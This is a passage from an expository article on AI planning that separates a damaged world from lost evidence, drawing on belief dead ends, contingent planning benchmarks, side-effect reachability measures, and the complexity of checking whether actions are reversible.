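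For the server, step 1 might pick "setting 3 is right" and produce the plan "apply setting 3, then check". If the check shows "not running", the agent rules out setting 3 and has seven candidates instead of eight. The agent learns the same thing in the fatal version, but the server is destroyed in all seven remaining states, so step 5 cannot find a plan. A wrong attempt that does lasting damage breaks the premise of belief-connectedness because it leads to a state from which nobody can reach the goal.

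If the agent cannot check the result and a wrong setting stops the server, the procedure fails earlier, at step 1. No plan leads to known success for any choice of s, so the planner reports failure before taking any action. The same happens with flip, and with the patient once no tests remain.

Brafman and Shani tested their planner on a puzzle called Wumpus, which shows the effect of lasting damage. An agent must cross a grid from one corner to the opposite corner, past monsters and pits hidden in squares near the diagonal. A monster's stench reaches the neighbouring squares, so the agent can locate a monster by smelling from several squares. In the usual form, the agent may not enter a square unless it knows the square is safe. Brafman and Shani removed this rule in two variants. In one, entering an unsafe square kills the agent, and in the other the agent runs back to the start.

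When a wrong step was fatal, the newer planner and its two variants failed on all three grid sizes. An older planner called CLG solved all three, averaging 17.7 actions on the smallest grid and 119.7 on the largest. When a wrong step only sent the agent back to the start, CLG found no solution within the time limit, but the basic version of the newer planner solved all three grids, averaging 13.1 actions on the smallest and 67.1 on the largest. It always walked into the doubtful square and accepted the restart, even far from the start, where smelling first would have taken fewer actions.

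CLG's success shows that the fatal variant had a safe solution from the start. Brafman and Shani's planner failed because it planned for a single assumed state, in which the next square was safe, so it did not check. Trial and error can therefore make an agent fail even before it reaches a belief dead end, if it guesses when it could still check the evidence. Brafman and Shani's *A Multi-Path Compilation Approach to Contingent Planning* describes another planner, which considers several possible results of each sensing action and is less prone to this mistake.

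In the worst case, each failure excludes only one state, but an agent can exclude more with fuller feedback. In the board game MasterMind, a player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs. With three pegs and four colours, there are 64 possible rows. The basic planner used only whether its guess was right, which excluded one row at a time, and needed 63.5 actions on average. A version that also used the number of correct colours and positions needed 26.8. Similarly, if the server reported "too high" or "too low" after each wrong setting, an agent could find the right one of eight in at most 4 attempts, and 2.6 on average, by always trying a setting near the middle of those that remain.

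The counting argument also depends on fixed effects. Suppose the right setting starts an idle server only nine times out of ten. If the agent applies setting 3 and the server doesn't start, the probability that 3 is right falls from 12.5 to 1.4 per cent, but setting 3 remains possible. The set of possible states therefore hasn't shrunk, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees success. In the harmless version, an agent that keeps cycling through all eight settings still succeeds with probability 1, because each full round starts the server nine times out of ten.

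An agent must also remember which settings have failed. If it forgets and picks one at random each time, it needs 8 attempts on average instead of 4.5, and there is no upper limit on the number of attempts.

How often such conditions hold outside benchmarks is another matter. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) deals with rovers that do maintenance and transport on the Moon, and starts from contingent planning, in which plans branch on later observations. It lists four assumptions of the standard model that fail there:

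- The description of the possible initial states is correct, whereas a rover's records drift away from the facts.
- Actions have fixed effects, whereas grasps and resets sometimes fail.
- Sensing takes no time, whereas requests to the ground have durations and can miss the period of contact.
- There are no dead ends, whereas a rover cannot restore a damaged connector.

Three of these failures affect the proof directly. If the records are wrong, the true state may be missing from the belief, in which case the agent will rule out every candidate without finding the right one. If the reset sometimes fails, a failed attempt may not rule out any candidate. A damaged connector removes the plan that step 5 relies on.

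In *Completeness of Online Planners for Partially Observable Deterministic Tasks*, Bonet, Formica and Ponte later developed a general framework for proving such guarantees, because earlier proofs often depended on features of one planner and one class of problems.

### What can make up for lost evidence

The server cases and the proof suggest three ways an agent can still be sure of success after losing the original evidence. It can try repairs until one works, if wrong attempts do no lasting harm and it can recognise success. It can use other evidence correlated with the lost fact. Or it can use a repair that works whatever the fact is.

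A wrong trial can set the agent back and still leave the goal within reach, as long as enough attempts remain. In Wumpus, for example, an agent sent back to the start can still reach the goal. If a server keeps working after two wrong settings but is destroyed by the third, an agent with no other evidence can try three of the eight settings, so it succeeds with probability 3/8. With the log that shows whether the setting is even, it can try three of the four remaining candidates, which raises the probability to 3/4. If a further record cuts the candidates to three or fewer, success is certain. Evidence that would be too weak on its own can therefore be enough when the agent can also make some mistakes.

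The agent can recognise failure instead of success, as long as it can tell the two apart before it has to stop. If the right setting locks in when tried, the agent doesn't need to recognise either, and trying every setting repairs the mistake in every case.

The remaining evidence must distinguish states that need different repairs, but it need not identify the exact state. If one drug cures diseases 1 and 2, losing the test that tells them apart is harmless. A shared cure for every pair of diseases doesn't guarantee success, though. Suppose drug A cures diseases 1 and 2, drug B cures 2 and 3, and drug C cures 1 and 3, while a wrong drug kills the patient. No drug cures all three diseases, so an agent without tests can guarantee at most a 2/3 chance of a cure.

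The definition of a belief dead end can mislead when evidence is imperfect. Suppose only two settings are still possible in the fatal version, both equally likely, and a sensor indicates the right one 85 per cent of the time, like listening in the tiger problem. The agent can consult the sensor as often as it likes, and the sensor's errors are independent. Once the sensor has indicated one setting three more times than the other, the probability that this setting is right is about 99.5 per cent. More readings can bring the probability as close to 100 per cent as the agent wants, but never all the way. The belief is a dead end by the definition, since no policy is certain to succeed, even though the agent can make the risk of failure very small. When evidence is noisy, the best achievable chance of success is more informative than whether the belief is a dead end.

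A repair that works whatever the fact is needs no observations. Bonet points out that when observations carry no information, a plan is a fixed sequence of actions that takes every possible initial state to a goal state. Applying all eight settings in the harmless version is such a sequence, and so is giving all the treatments when wrong ones do no harm. The reset in the previous section's circuit-testing example is another. It destroys the evidence about where the machine started, but someone who only wants the machine in state 1 does not need that evidence.

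The agent must be able to make such a repair from every state that is still possible, including those that its own wrong attempts may have produced. In the fatal version, a reinstallation that accepts any setting would repair an idle server, but no action repairs a server that a wrong guess has destroyed. An agent that can either reinstall or try a setting should therefore reinstall first.

### Planning when no policy works in every case

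Sometimes none of these options is available. A planner that accepts only guaranteed plans then returns nothing, even if the agent could succeed in most cases. *Planning for Contingencies* describes this limitation in the planner Cassandra, which can produce a plan only if the goal is achievable in every contingency.

One remedy it considers is to let the planner assume that the goal fails in some branches. Ideally, the planner would do this only after finding that no complete plan exists. But it may never find this out, because it can keep extending partial plans, with each new step adding conditions to satisfy. The suggested compromise is to let the planner assume failure at any time, but with a fixed penalty high enough that it does so only where the goal cannot be achieved. If the penalty is too low, the planner may give up on cases it could have solved.

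Kolobov and colleagues define three classes of problem in which dead ends can occur for agents that see the full state, each with weaker assumptions than the one before. In *Unavoidable deadends in deterministic partially observable contingent planning*, Shtutland, Shmaryahu and colleagues (2023) study agents that cannot see the full state, in problems where no plan reaches the goal from every initial state but some plans reach it from some of those states. They call a dead end unavoidable if the agent cannot escape it by choosing another plan.

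Shtutland and colleagues adapt planners in two ways to problems where success cannot be guaranteed. An active planner first tries to find out whether the goal is reachable from the true state before working towards it. A lazy planner works towards the goal immediately and identifies dead ends as it meets them. They apply both approaches to planners that prepare a complete plan in advance and to planners that choose their actions as they go, and compare how they perform in different cases.

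Suppose the note is intact but the server may already have a failed disk that nobody can replace. An active planner would test the disk first and skip the rest of the work if it had failed. A lazy planner would read the note and apply the setting, and would discover the failed disk when the server did not start. The better approach depends on how much effort the test takes and how likely the disk is to have failed.

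After the agent has overwritten the note in the fatal version, neither active nor lazy planning can raise the chance of success above 1/8. An active planner has nothing to sort out in advance, because the server can be started from all eight states and no harmless observation distinguishes them. A lazy planner would apply a setting and discover the dead end only after causing it.

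## Is this a separate kind of irreversibility?

Most people would call it irreversible when an agent overwrites the unread note in the fatal version of the server example, although the server is exactly as it was. The case for treating this as a separate kind of irreversibility has four premises:

1. A mistake is recoverable if the agent can still reach the goal, whether or not the earlier state ever returns.
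2. Before the erasure, the agent had a policy that was certain to reach the goal.
3. After the erasure, a fully informed agent could still reach the goal from every possible state.
4. After the erasure, the actual agent has no policy that is certain to reach the goal.

If all four hold, the erasure has taken away something the agent needed, which is evidence about which setting is right. The loss can't be in the server's condition, because that is good enough for anyone who knows the setting. The second premise excludes cases like Brafman and Shani's flip problem, in which the agent starts in a belief dead end and no action has destroyed anything.

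Planning theory has long distinguished physical obstacles from missing information. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, points out that an agent with incomplete knowledge must consider both whether a plan's physical prerequisites hold and whether it has the information to carry the plan out. After the erasure, the agent is still physically able to apply the right setting but doesn't know which setting that is.

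The word "can" blurs this difference. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. Intuitively, Maisy cannot open it. But on a common analysis, "can" means that something happens in at least one possible situation compatible with the relevant facts. By that analysis she can open the safe, because nothing about it or her fingers prevents her from dialling the right numbers. Similarly, "it is possible to start the server" can be true when "the agent is able to start the server" is false.

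### The record as part of the world

One objection is that destroying this information does not need its own category of irreversibility. A note is a physical object, so destroying it damages the world just as breaking a vase does. The disk held one pattern before the agent acted and now holds another, and the agent cannot restore the old one. The server is only part of the world, so its good condition does not show that the world is undamaged.

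This is correct if recovery means restoring the exact earlier state. That state includes the text of the note, so the erasure is a loss even if the server starts. But if recovery means reaching the goal, the note matters only for the information in it. If a colleague phones the agent and tells it the right number, the agent can start the server even though the note is still blank.

The phone call also changes the physical world, since the number is now in the agent's memory. Information always needs a physical carrier, but paper, a disk or a colleague's memory could hold the number equally well, whereas only something that performs the same function can replace a destroyed server.

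Restoration is also a less simple standard than the objection assumes, because it depends on who is supposed to do the restoring. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want to discourage agents from needless disruption. They measure how reachable a state y is from a state x. If the number of steps makes no difference, their measure is

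R(x; y) = max over policies π of P(N_π(x; y) < ∞)

where N_π(x; y) is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y. One of the penalties they consider is 1 − R, which is 1 if the agent can never get back and 0 if some policy is certain to.

Suppose the right setting is 5 and the agent can write on the note. After the agent overwrites it, the policy "write 5" restores the old text, so R is 1 and the penalty is 0. The agent cannot know that this policy is the right one, but the maximum includes it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, which suits their examples of vases and boxes. The measure they prefer averages the loss of reachability over all states, so breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one. It uses the same R, so it also assigns no penalty for overwriting the note.

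Someone who calls the overwritten note irreversible damage must therefore mean that the agent actually present cannot restore it. If the disk still works, the only obstacle to restoring the note is that the agent lacks the evidence to know what the old text was.

### Treating beliefs as states

Another objection is that losing the information needed for a repair can be described mathematically as an ordinary dead end. Planners often treat each belief as a state. The agent always has access to its own belief, and each action and observation leads from one belief to the next. A goal belief is one in which every state the agent considers possible satisfies the goal, and a belief is a dead end if no path leads from it to a goal belief.

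Brafman and Shani's planner relies on a translation of this kind. For a proposition p, the translation adds a proposition Kp, meaning the agent knows p, along with propositions describing what would be true for each possible initial state. The translated problem then goes to an ordinary planner that doesn't represent belief separately. Brafman and Shani prove that, for any given true initial state, the translated problem has a solution exactly when some plan leads the agent to a belief that satisfies the goal. The translation therefore doesn't distinguish between a patient nobody can diagnose and a patient nobody can cure, since there is no plan in either case.

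The equivalence holds, at least for strict belief dead ends. (In the fatal version, an agent that can check the server after the erasure still has a 1/8 chance of knowing that the server runs, so its belief state has a low chance of success but is not a dead end in the sense of Kolobov and colleagues.) But the translation doesn't show which remedies would work. One way to identify them is to tell the agent the fact it needs for the repair and change nothing else. This raises the agent's best chance of starting the server from 1/8 to 1 if it has overwritten the note, but the chance stays at 0 if a wrong setting has destroyed the server. A forgotten copy or a witness can provide a way out of a belief dead end, but neither can restart a destroyed server.

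A critic could answer that a forgotten copy only shows that the model was incomplete, since there would have been no dead end if the model had included the copy. An incomplete model can also make a state dead end look final, since somebody may turn up with a spare server. So either kind of dead end is final only relative to a model. The two kinds still differ, because information alone can get an agent out of a belief dead end but not out of a state dead end.

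Because of this asymmetry, the agent in the fatal version has a reason to leave the server alone as long as a copy might still be found. A guess would turn the belief dead end into a state dead end seven times out of eight, and finding a copy afterwards would not help. Once the server is destroyed, the agent no longer has this reason to wait.

### Someone else may know

People usually think of irreversibility as a fact about the world and ignorance as a fact about a person. If a colleague remembers the right setting, the agent's action doesn't seem irreversible. The agent just doesn't know what to do, as if it had never heard of the note.

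But not all ignorance can be remedied. An agent that has not read the note is just as uncertain when the note is intact as when it is blank, though it can resolve that uncertainty only if the note is intact. Erasing the note removed the means of reducing the uncertainty, and "irreversible" describes that change.

If the agent can ask the colleague, asking is one of its policies, success is still guaranteed, and the belief is not a dead end. If the agent has no way to reach the colleague, it is in a belief dead end, but the team as a whole is not. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), a paper on the logic of coalitions, gives a wartime example of the same situation. British forces want to save a convoy and have received a report on what the Germans will do. They know they have a strategy that would save it, but they don't know which it is. Part of what they need is the location of mines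 laid by the Russians, who presumably know it.

So a claim that evidence is gone needs to specify for whom. The same is true of claims about ordinary reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates the actions of software agents relative to a "principal", the actor whose authority and means of recovery are in question. If an agent gives up an access right that only an administrator can grant again, the change is hard for the agent to undo and routine for the administrator. The change is still real even though the administrator can easily reverse it. If nobody knows the number and no trace of it remains, the objection doesn't apply.

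### An overwritten document

The argument is easiest to accept when there are eight settings and the server still responds to the right one. It is harder to accept when an agent has overwritten the only copy of a 1,000-byte document, nobody remembers what it said, and the goal is to recover the original text.

The document was 8,000 bits long, so it had 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Each could be typed in at most 1,000 keystrokes. All four premises of the argument seem to hold, including the one about the fully informed agent, who could type the text. But if all contents are equally likely, the actual agent's best chance of restoring the text is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸. Even if knowing what kind of document it was left only one bit of uncertainty per byte, about 10³⁰¹ texts would still be possible.

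The agent knows that a correct sequence of keystrokes exists, but not which one it is. Logicians call this *de dicto* knowledge of a strategy, whereas *de re* knowledge means knowing of a particular strategy that it works. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) gives the example of a game in which agent A secretly chooses 0 or 1, and then agent B chooses. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins otherwise. B knows that one of her moves wins, but not which one, and the paper concludes that an effective strategy ideally requires *de re* knowledge. B can still guess and win half the time. The agent with the document is in the same logical position, so only the probabilities show how much worse off it is.

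Apart from the numbers involved, the document also differs from the server because the server still responds to the right setting, which is why trial and error works in the harmless version. Once every trace of the old text is gone, the text no longer affects anything that happens. Knowing it would not improve any prediction, so it isn't part of the present state in the usual sense. A modeller has to add it only because the goal refers to it. In this strict belief dead end, an agent that typed all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts would at some point have the right one on the screen but would not recognise it.

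The description "repairable in principle" is therefore of doubtful use, at least in one sense, because it applies to every erased document on a disk that still works, whatever the text was. For example, one version of Krakovna and colleagues' measure multiplies reachability by a fixed factor for each step needed to restore the earlier state. With a factor of 0.999 and one byte restored per step, the overwritten 1,000-byte document has a reachability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The value would be the same if the agent could retype the document from a second screen.

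Calling the lost document "repairable in principle" still means that finding its text would be enough to restore it. A perfect copy would serve every purpose that depends only on the text, whereas even a perfect photograph of a burned painting would not bring the painting back. But a document can be repairable in this sense even if there is little chance of finding the text.

How much information the agent must recover depends on the goal. If the document was a set of instructions and any working instructions would do, the agent can write new ones. If the goal is the exact text, even a good partial record may be of little use. For example, if the document was 1,000 bytes long, a 256-bit checksum in a log would still leave about 2⁷⁷⁴⁴ candidates.

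### A damaged world and missing evidence

Whether the world is repairable and whether the evidence survives can vary independently, which gives four combinations. In the table, "repairable" means that a fully informed agent could reach the goal.

| | The evidence survives | The evidence is gone |
|---|---|---|
| **The world is repairable** | The server is idle and the note is intact. | The server is idle, but the agent has overwritten the unread note. |
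| **The world is not repairable** | An agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, and a log shows what it sent and to whom. The goal was that no outsider should learn the contents. | The agent has sent the file and then deleted the log. |

The upper right cell contains belief dead ends, but not every case in it is one. The harmless version of the server example is in that cell but is not a belief dead end, because the agent could still try all eight settings.

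In the lower row, the log makes no difference to the original goal, because the stranger may have read the file either way. It does matter for a lesser goal, such as warning the people whose details were in the file, because the agent needs it to know whom to warn. If the log is deleted, a fully informed agent could still send the right warnings, but the actual agent cannot be sure of doing so. Deleting the log therefore adds a belief dead end for the lesser goal to the state dead end for the original one.

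Finding a copy or a witness moves a case from the right column to the left. Evidence cannot move a case from the lower row to the upper one, but a wrong guess can move a case from the upper row to the lower.

### Where research on software agents draws the line

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the distinction in the table. It studies several language-model agents working on the same live system, where the software coordinating them sometimes has to undo one agent's change. The paper notes that it is often impossible to work out how to reverse a change afterwards, because the change has destroyed the information needed to do so. Deleting a database is one such change, but it can be undone if the database's structure and rows are saved beforehand. The paper puts a few other operations, such as sending external mail or making a payment, in a separate group because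 they can't be reversed at all.

Lyu and colleagues also use the term "blind write" for an action that sets a value regardless of what it replaces, such as overwriting a configuration entry. Blind writes are many-to-one, meaning that different old values can be replaced by the same new value. The first write erases the old value, and repeating it does no further harm.

*Parallax* (2026), which describes a security design for agents, holds that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible, because the system saves the affected state before any destructive step. Sent emails and published messages are outside that control and may be impossible to take back. Reversing an action inside the system depends entirely on the saved state, so if the system fails to recognise an overwrite as destructive and takes no snapshot, the old contents may be lost for good.

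Waghmare and Sufi give a finer division. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone or something has recorded the prior state in full, in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can fail any one of these three requirements and meet the other two. Overwriting the only copy of a private note leaves no record to restore it from. An agent that gives up an access right only an administrator can return lacks the authority to undo the change, even if a log fully records the old arrangement. After publishing a message, an agent that kept the earlier version of the page can put it back at once, but it can't undo what outsiders have already seen. Only the first of these failures involves lost evidence.

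Waghmare and Sufi's final ratings are coarser than the requirements. The scale runs from R0, for actions with no effect, to R4, for irreversible ones. R4 covers both disclosure and unrecoverable destruction, though an optional field can mark disclosure separately. The requirements concern only restoration, but the scale also includes R2, for actions after which a further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost. An agent may therefore fail to restore a state and still get what it needs.

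Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, ask what happens when a user changes the task while an agent is already working on it. They divide actions into four classes according to their effect on the world:

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file | The cost of the inverse, usually small |
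| Compensable | Has no inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket | An unavoidable cost |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one | A settled payment; deleting unique data with no backup | The agent cannot fully satisfy the new task |

The last row lists lost evidence next to a settled payment. The two may well be equivalent for an agent that has to respond at once. But if a forgotten copy of the data turned up, the deletion would become reversible, whereas a copy of the receipt would not cancel the payment.

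A more serious difficulty is Zhai and colleagues' claim that knowledge is never the bottleneck because an agent can always roll back its epistemic state by cutting its context short. They distinguish this epistemic state, meaning the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, from the state of the world, which the agent can only partly roll back.

Cutting the context returns the agent to an earlier memory, but that memory may no longer match the world. Suppose an agent overwrites the unread note and then cuts its context back to just before the overwrite. It now remembers an intact note, but the real note is blank. The agent's belief no longer contains the true state, and the number is no easier to find than before the cut.

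The cut can also destroy evidence itself. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight and then reads a confirmation code that a website displays only once. Going back to before the booking deletes the only copy of the code. Zhai and colleagues accept in an appendix that reading can yield relevant information, and they expect the language model that checks for conflicts to take it into account. But that check determines how far back to go, and cannot recover what the cut removes.

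Zhai and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about this risk. The user's change arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so their method had almost nothing to cut. In the main set of 1,008 runs, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart. On the travel task, it scored 3.30 out of 5 and a full restart scored 3.28. They attribute the higher score to the agent's earlier research, which a restart throws away. The difference is far too small to support that explanation, but the explanation assumes that discarding context can make an agent perform worse.

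Earlier work also assumed that missing knowledge cannot be the obstacle. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) notes that changes to the world can lead to dead ends, such as when an agent deletes records of orders, but says that actions that acquire or transform information never make a later action inadmissible. This is true in the server example, where an agent that has lost the number may still apply any setting but doesn't know which one to apply. It is false in Brafman and Shani's medical example, where the agent may give a treatment only if it knows that the patient has the disease.

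*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view to Zhai and colleagues. In its example, a programming agent inspects several files, decides that one function is causing a test to fail, and shortens its record to that conclusion. If the fix doesn't work, the agent needs to know which observations led to the conclusion and whether they allow another interpretation, but those observations are no longer in its memory.

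### Information that cannot be withdrawn

Disclosure is the opposite problem to lost evidence, because someone who should not have the information has it, whereas after an erasure nobody who needs it does. A copy in a forgotten backup can reverse an erasure, but as Waghmare and Sufi put it, a backup cannot undo a disclosure, and every additional copy makes the disclosure worse.

An erasure is hard to undo because it merges different states into one. Undoing a disclosure would require that same kind of merging, since the recipient's memory would have to become the same as if the message had never arrived, whatever the message was. This would be easy on the sender's own disk, but a disclosure is hard to undo because the sender has no control over the recipient's memory and usually cannot tell how many further copies exist.

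An agent that discloses information may know exactly what it disclosed and to whom, so missing evidence is not what prevents repair. If the goal was to keep outsiders from learning the contents, even a fully informed agent cannot achieve it once an outsider has read them. Sometimes the agent can still achieve a broader goal. For example, it can secure an account again by changing a leaked password, even though the old password is still public, but nobody can replace a leaked medical history.

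The same act can expose a secret and preserve information needed for a repair. Suppose an agent mails the unread note to a stranger and then overwrites the original. The stranger's copy is a harm if the setting was supposed to be secret, but it is also the only place left to find the setting if the agent wants to start the server.

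## Checking in advance whether a repair will remain possible

An agent could avoid many of these losses by checking, before it acts, whether it would still be able to repair a mistake. Planning researchers have developed two kinds of check. One searches for later actions that would undo a given action. The other determines whether the agent, given its belief, can still reach the goal with probability 1.

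### Reverse plans

A shopper who notices the wrong milk in her cart can put it back, take the right one and carry on with her list. *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2004) generalises this to any agent that monitors its own plan. When the agent finds that the world is not as it expected, it works out which step went wrong, returns to the state before that step and continues from there.

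To undo an action, the agent uses a reverse plan, which is a sequence of actions that, when carried out right after that action, always returns the agent to the state it was in before. The same sequence has to work whatever that earlier state was.

In one example, an agent can throw or carry blocks. If it throws block a from block c towards block d, a may land anywhere, but carrying it to c always puts it back. This reverse plan works because the description of the throw includes where the block came from. "Carry a to d" doesn't specify where a was before, so it has no reverse plan of its own, but it can be part of a longer sequence that has one. If the agent throws a block from place 1, carries it, throws it again and carries it again, then carrying it once more, to place 1, undoes all four moves.

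Eiter and colleagues find reverse plans with conformant planning, which means planning without any observations. The method is easy to follow on a note that says either 1 or 2, for an agent that can blank the note or write either number on it:

1. Add a copy of the text to the description of the state, which no action can change. The possible starting states, each written as text and copy, are (1, 1) and (2, 2).
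2. Apply the action in question. Overwriting the note gives (blank, 1) and (blank, 2).
3. Look for a sequence after which the text matches the copy in every case. "Write 1" gives (1, 1) and (1, 2), and "write 2" gives (2, 1) and (2, 2).

Every sequence leaves the same text in both cases, so the search must fail, as the merging proof implies. It would succeed for an action called "replace 1 with a blank", which the agent can take only if the note says 1. The only starting state would then be (1, 1), and "write 1" would be a reverse plan. But an agent that has not read the note can't tell which of the two replacements it is making.

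The planner can find reverse plans beforehand and store them in a library. When something goes wrong, the agent goes back through its actions from last to first and looks up a reverse plan for each, which takes only polynomial time. Building the library is much harder, because deciding whether a reverse plan of polynomially bounded length exists is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class probably well beyond NP.

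A reverse plan in the library can also include a condition on the state after the action. Two entries would be enough to restore the note, "if setting 1 is right, write 1" and "if setting 2 is right, write 2". Anyone who can see the whole state can use them, because the note always recorded the right setting, but the agent sees a blank note and an idle server in both cases, so it can't tell which entry applies.

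### Undo plans that may use the earlier state

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines an action as undoable if, for every reachable state s in which the agent can take it, some sequence of actions leads from the result back to s. The sequence can depend on s, even if the action has erased the difference between s and another possible earlier state.

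Whether an action can be undone can be checked in advance by contingent planning. The planner has to find a plan that leads from every possible result of the action back to the state before it. The agent can observe facts that the action does not change, so the plan can branch on them. For example, to undo switching off a satellite's instrument, the agent has to switch it on again, which erases the calibration, and then turn the satellite to a calibration target. The plan can branch on where the satellite is pointing, which determines the turn required, because switching off the instrument did not change it.

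Overwritten facts, whose earlier values the action's preconditions don't fix, need different treatment. Daum and colleagues create a separate planning problem for each combination of earlier values. For the note that says 1 or 2, the test goes as follows:

1. Overwriting changes the text whatever it was, so the text is an overwritten fact.
2. In one planning problem the note is blank and has to say 1 again. The plan is "write 1".
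3. In the other the note is blank and has to say 2 again. The plan is "write 2".
4. Both problems have a solution, so overwriting the note is undoable.

Nobody has to find out which of the two problems is real. Daum and colleagues also consider a single planning problem in which the earlier values are unknown facts, but they would add an action that observes those values, so overwriting would still pass the check. If the agent could observe neither the earlier values nor the right setting, the planner would find no plan and overwriting would fail.

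Their definition suits a planner that sees the full state and is used to identify actions that might lead to a state dead end. Overwriting a note is not such an action if the planner could rewrite the note. The definition is unsuitable for an agent that must do the repair itself and has not saved the old value.

Daum and colleagues also define a weaker property, rectifiability, which requires only that everything true before the action can be made true again, even if extra facts have become true in the meantime. In a benchmark about watching a film, rewinding the film can't be undone, because no action makes it "not rewound" again. Rewinding is still rectifiable, because the agent can reset the counter, which is the only thing that rewinding disturbed.

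### How well the test works in practice

For their main experiments, Daum and colleagues tested rectifiability on 35 domains from the international planning competitions of 1998 to 2014. They first excluded every action that a simple one-step check showed to be rectifiable. From the rest they sampled up to 50 actions of each type in four instances of each domain, which produced 48,800 planning problems. Each run had a limit of 10 minutes and 4 gigabytes.

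The one-step check covered every action in nine domains. The planner found longer undo plans in four domains, including Miconic, which is also one of the nine. It proved many actions non-rectifiable in 17 domains, and did so reliably in six of those. It found most undo plans in under a second. The exceptions were the plans for undoing switching the satellite's instrument off and on, which took 261 and 266 seconds to find and contained 20 and 26 ordinary actions, respectively, plus six observations each.

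Most proofs that no undo plan exists were quick as well. A preprocessing step was enough for 52 per cent of them and took 0.1 seconds on average. For another 47 per cent, the planner's first estimate of the distance to the goal showed that the goal was unreachable, after 6.1 seconds on average. Only 1 per cent required a search. Trying every state separately would have been infeasible, because an average of 174 untouched facts were relevant to each problem, which allows up to 2¹⁷⁴ combinations.

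A negative result doesn't prove that an action can't be undone, because the test may include states that can never occur. In one domain, every action could be undone in all reachable states, but the test classified many actions as non-rectifiable.

The cloud experiment is closer to the server example. Administrators of rented servers often have to stop and restart a machine to change it, which may overwrite properties that no later command can restore. Earlier work had modelled 35 operations of Amazon's cloud service and tested them with a tool that examined only some of the relevant states, so it could wrongly report that an operation could be undone. Daum and colleagues' undoability test classified all the operations correctly in a total of about 15 seconds. The only one that can't be undone creates a group of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, and it is still rectifiable.

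An administrator can use the test to find out whether any command can set a property back to its old value. The test does not check whether anyone has recorded that value, so it can count a property as reversible even if nobody knows what the old value was.

### One undo plan for every case

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) brought these definitions into one framework in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*. They introduced the name "uniform reversibility" for the property that one reverse plan works in every case. Eiter and colleagues' unconditional reverse plans have this property, but Daum and colleagues' undo plans need not.

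*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) proves a strict limit on any single reverse plan that must work in every state where the agent can take the action. If the action's precondition mentions everything the action changes, the reverse plan can involve only variables that appear in that precondition. For example, driving a truck from A to B requires the truck to be at A. If the only way back is through C, "drive to C, drive to A" is a reverse plan because it involves only the truck's position. But if a destination must be free before a truck can enter it, the plan also depends on whether C is free, so it no longer works in every state.

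This is again because a reverse plan that sets a further fact to true merges earlier states that differ only in that fact. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to extend the theorem to general action descriptions such as "load any package into any truck".

Both papers allow a condition on the state before the action, which makes uniform reversibility useful for an agent with incomplete knowledge. If the condition describes the agent's belief, an action is uniformly reversible under it exactly when one fixed sequence of actions restores the earlier state in every case the agent considers possible. Overwriting the note fails this test if the agent has not read it, but passes if the agent has read it and knows it contains "5", because then there is only one text to restore.

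Chrpa and colleagues also describe dividing the possible earlier states into groups, each with its own reverse plan. If the groups cover every case, the action is reversible, though not uniformly. In the note example, the note contained 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The agent has to know which group it started in to choose the plan, and it can't find that out after the overwrite.

The table compares the verdicts on an unread note that says 1 or 2, for an agent that can write on it.

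| What the undo plan may depend on | Plan for restoring the note | Does overwriting count as undoable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None, since "write 1" is wrong if the note said 2 | No |
| What the agent can observe afterwards | None, since the agent sees a blank note and an idle server in both cases | No |
| The full state afterwards | "Write the number of the right setting" | Yes |
| The state before the action | "Write what the note said" | Yes |

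If the overwritten text had been a document that affected nothing else, the full state afterwards would contain no trace of it. The overwrite would then be undoable only under the definition in the last row.

This choice matters for a proposal by Canonaco and colleagues that software agents ask for human approval before taking any action whose cost of reversal has no acceptable upper limit. The proposal builds on *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes reversals that may succeed from reversals that are guaranteed. Canonaco and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, and they allow a different undo policy for each earlier state. Overwriting the unread note would then have a guaranteed reversal that takes one write, so the agent could go ahead without asking.

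Requiring one policy for all earlier states would not change this verdict for an intact note, because the policy can depend on the current state, which includes the right setting. The proposal would protect the note only if the policy were limited to what the agent can observe.

These tests can require a lot of computation. When every fact is either true or false, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Daum and colleagues use contingent planning, which is EXPSPACE-hard in general, although their experiments show that many actual cases are easy.

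For general action descriptions, the results in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* depend on which states have to be covered:

| Question about a general action description | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it reversible in all states that satisfy an arbitrary first-order formula? | Undecidable |
| The same, with a fixed finite set of objects | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Does one reverse plan work in every state where the action applies? | PSPACE-complete |
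| The same, with a polynomial limit on the plan's length | NP-complete |

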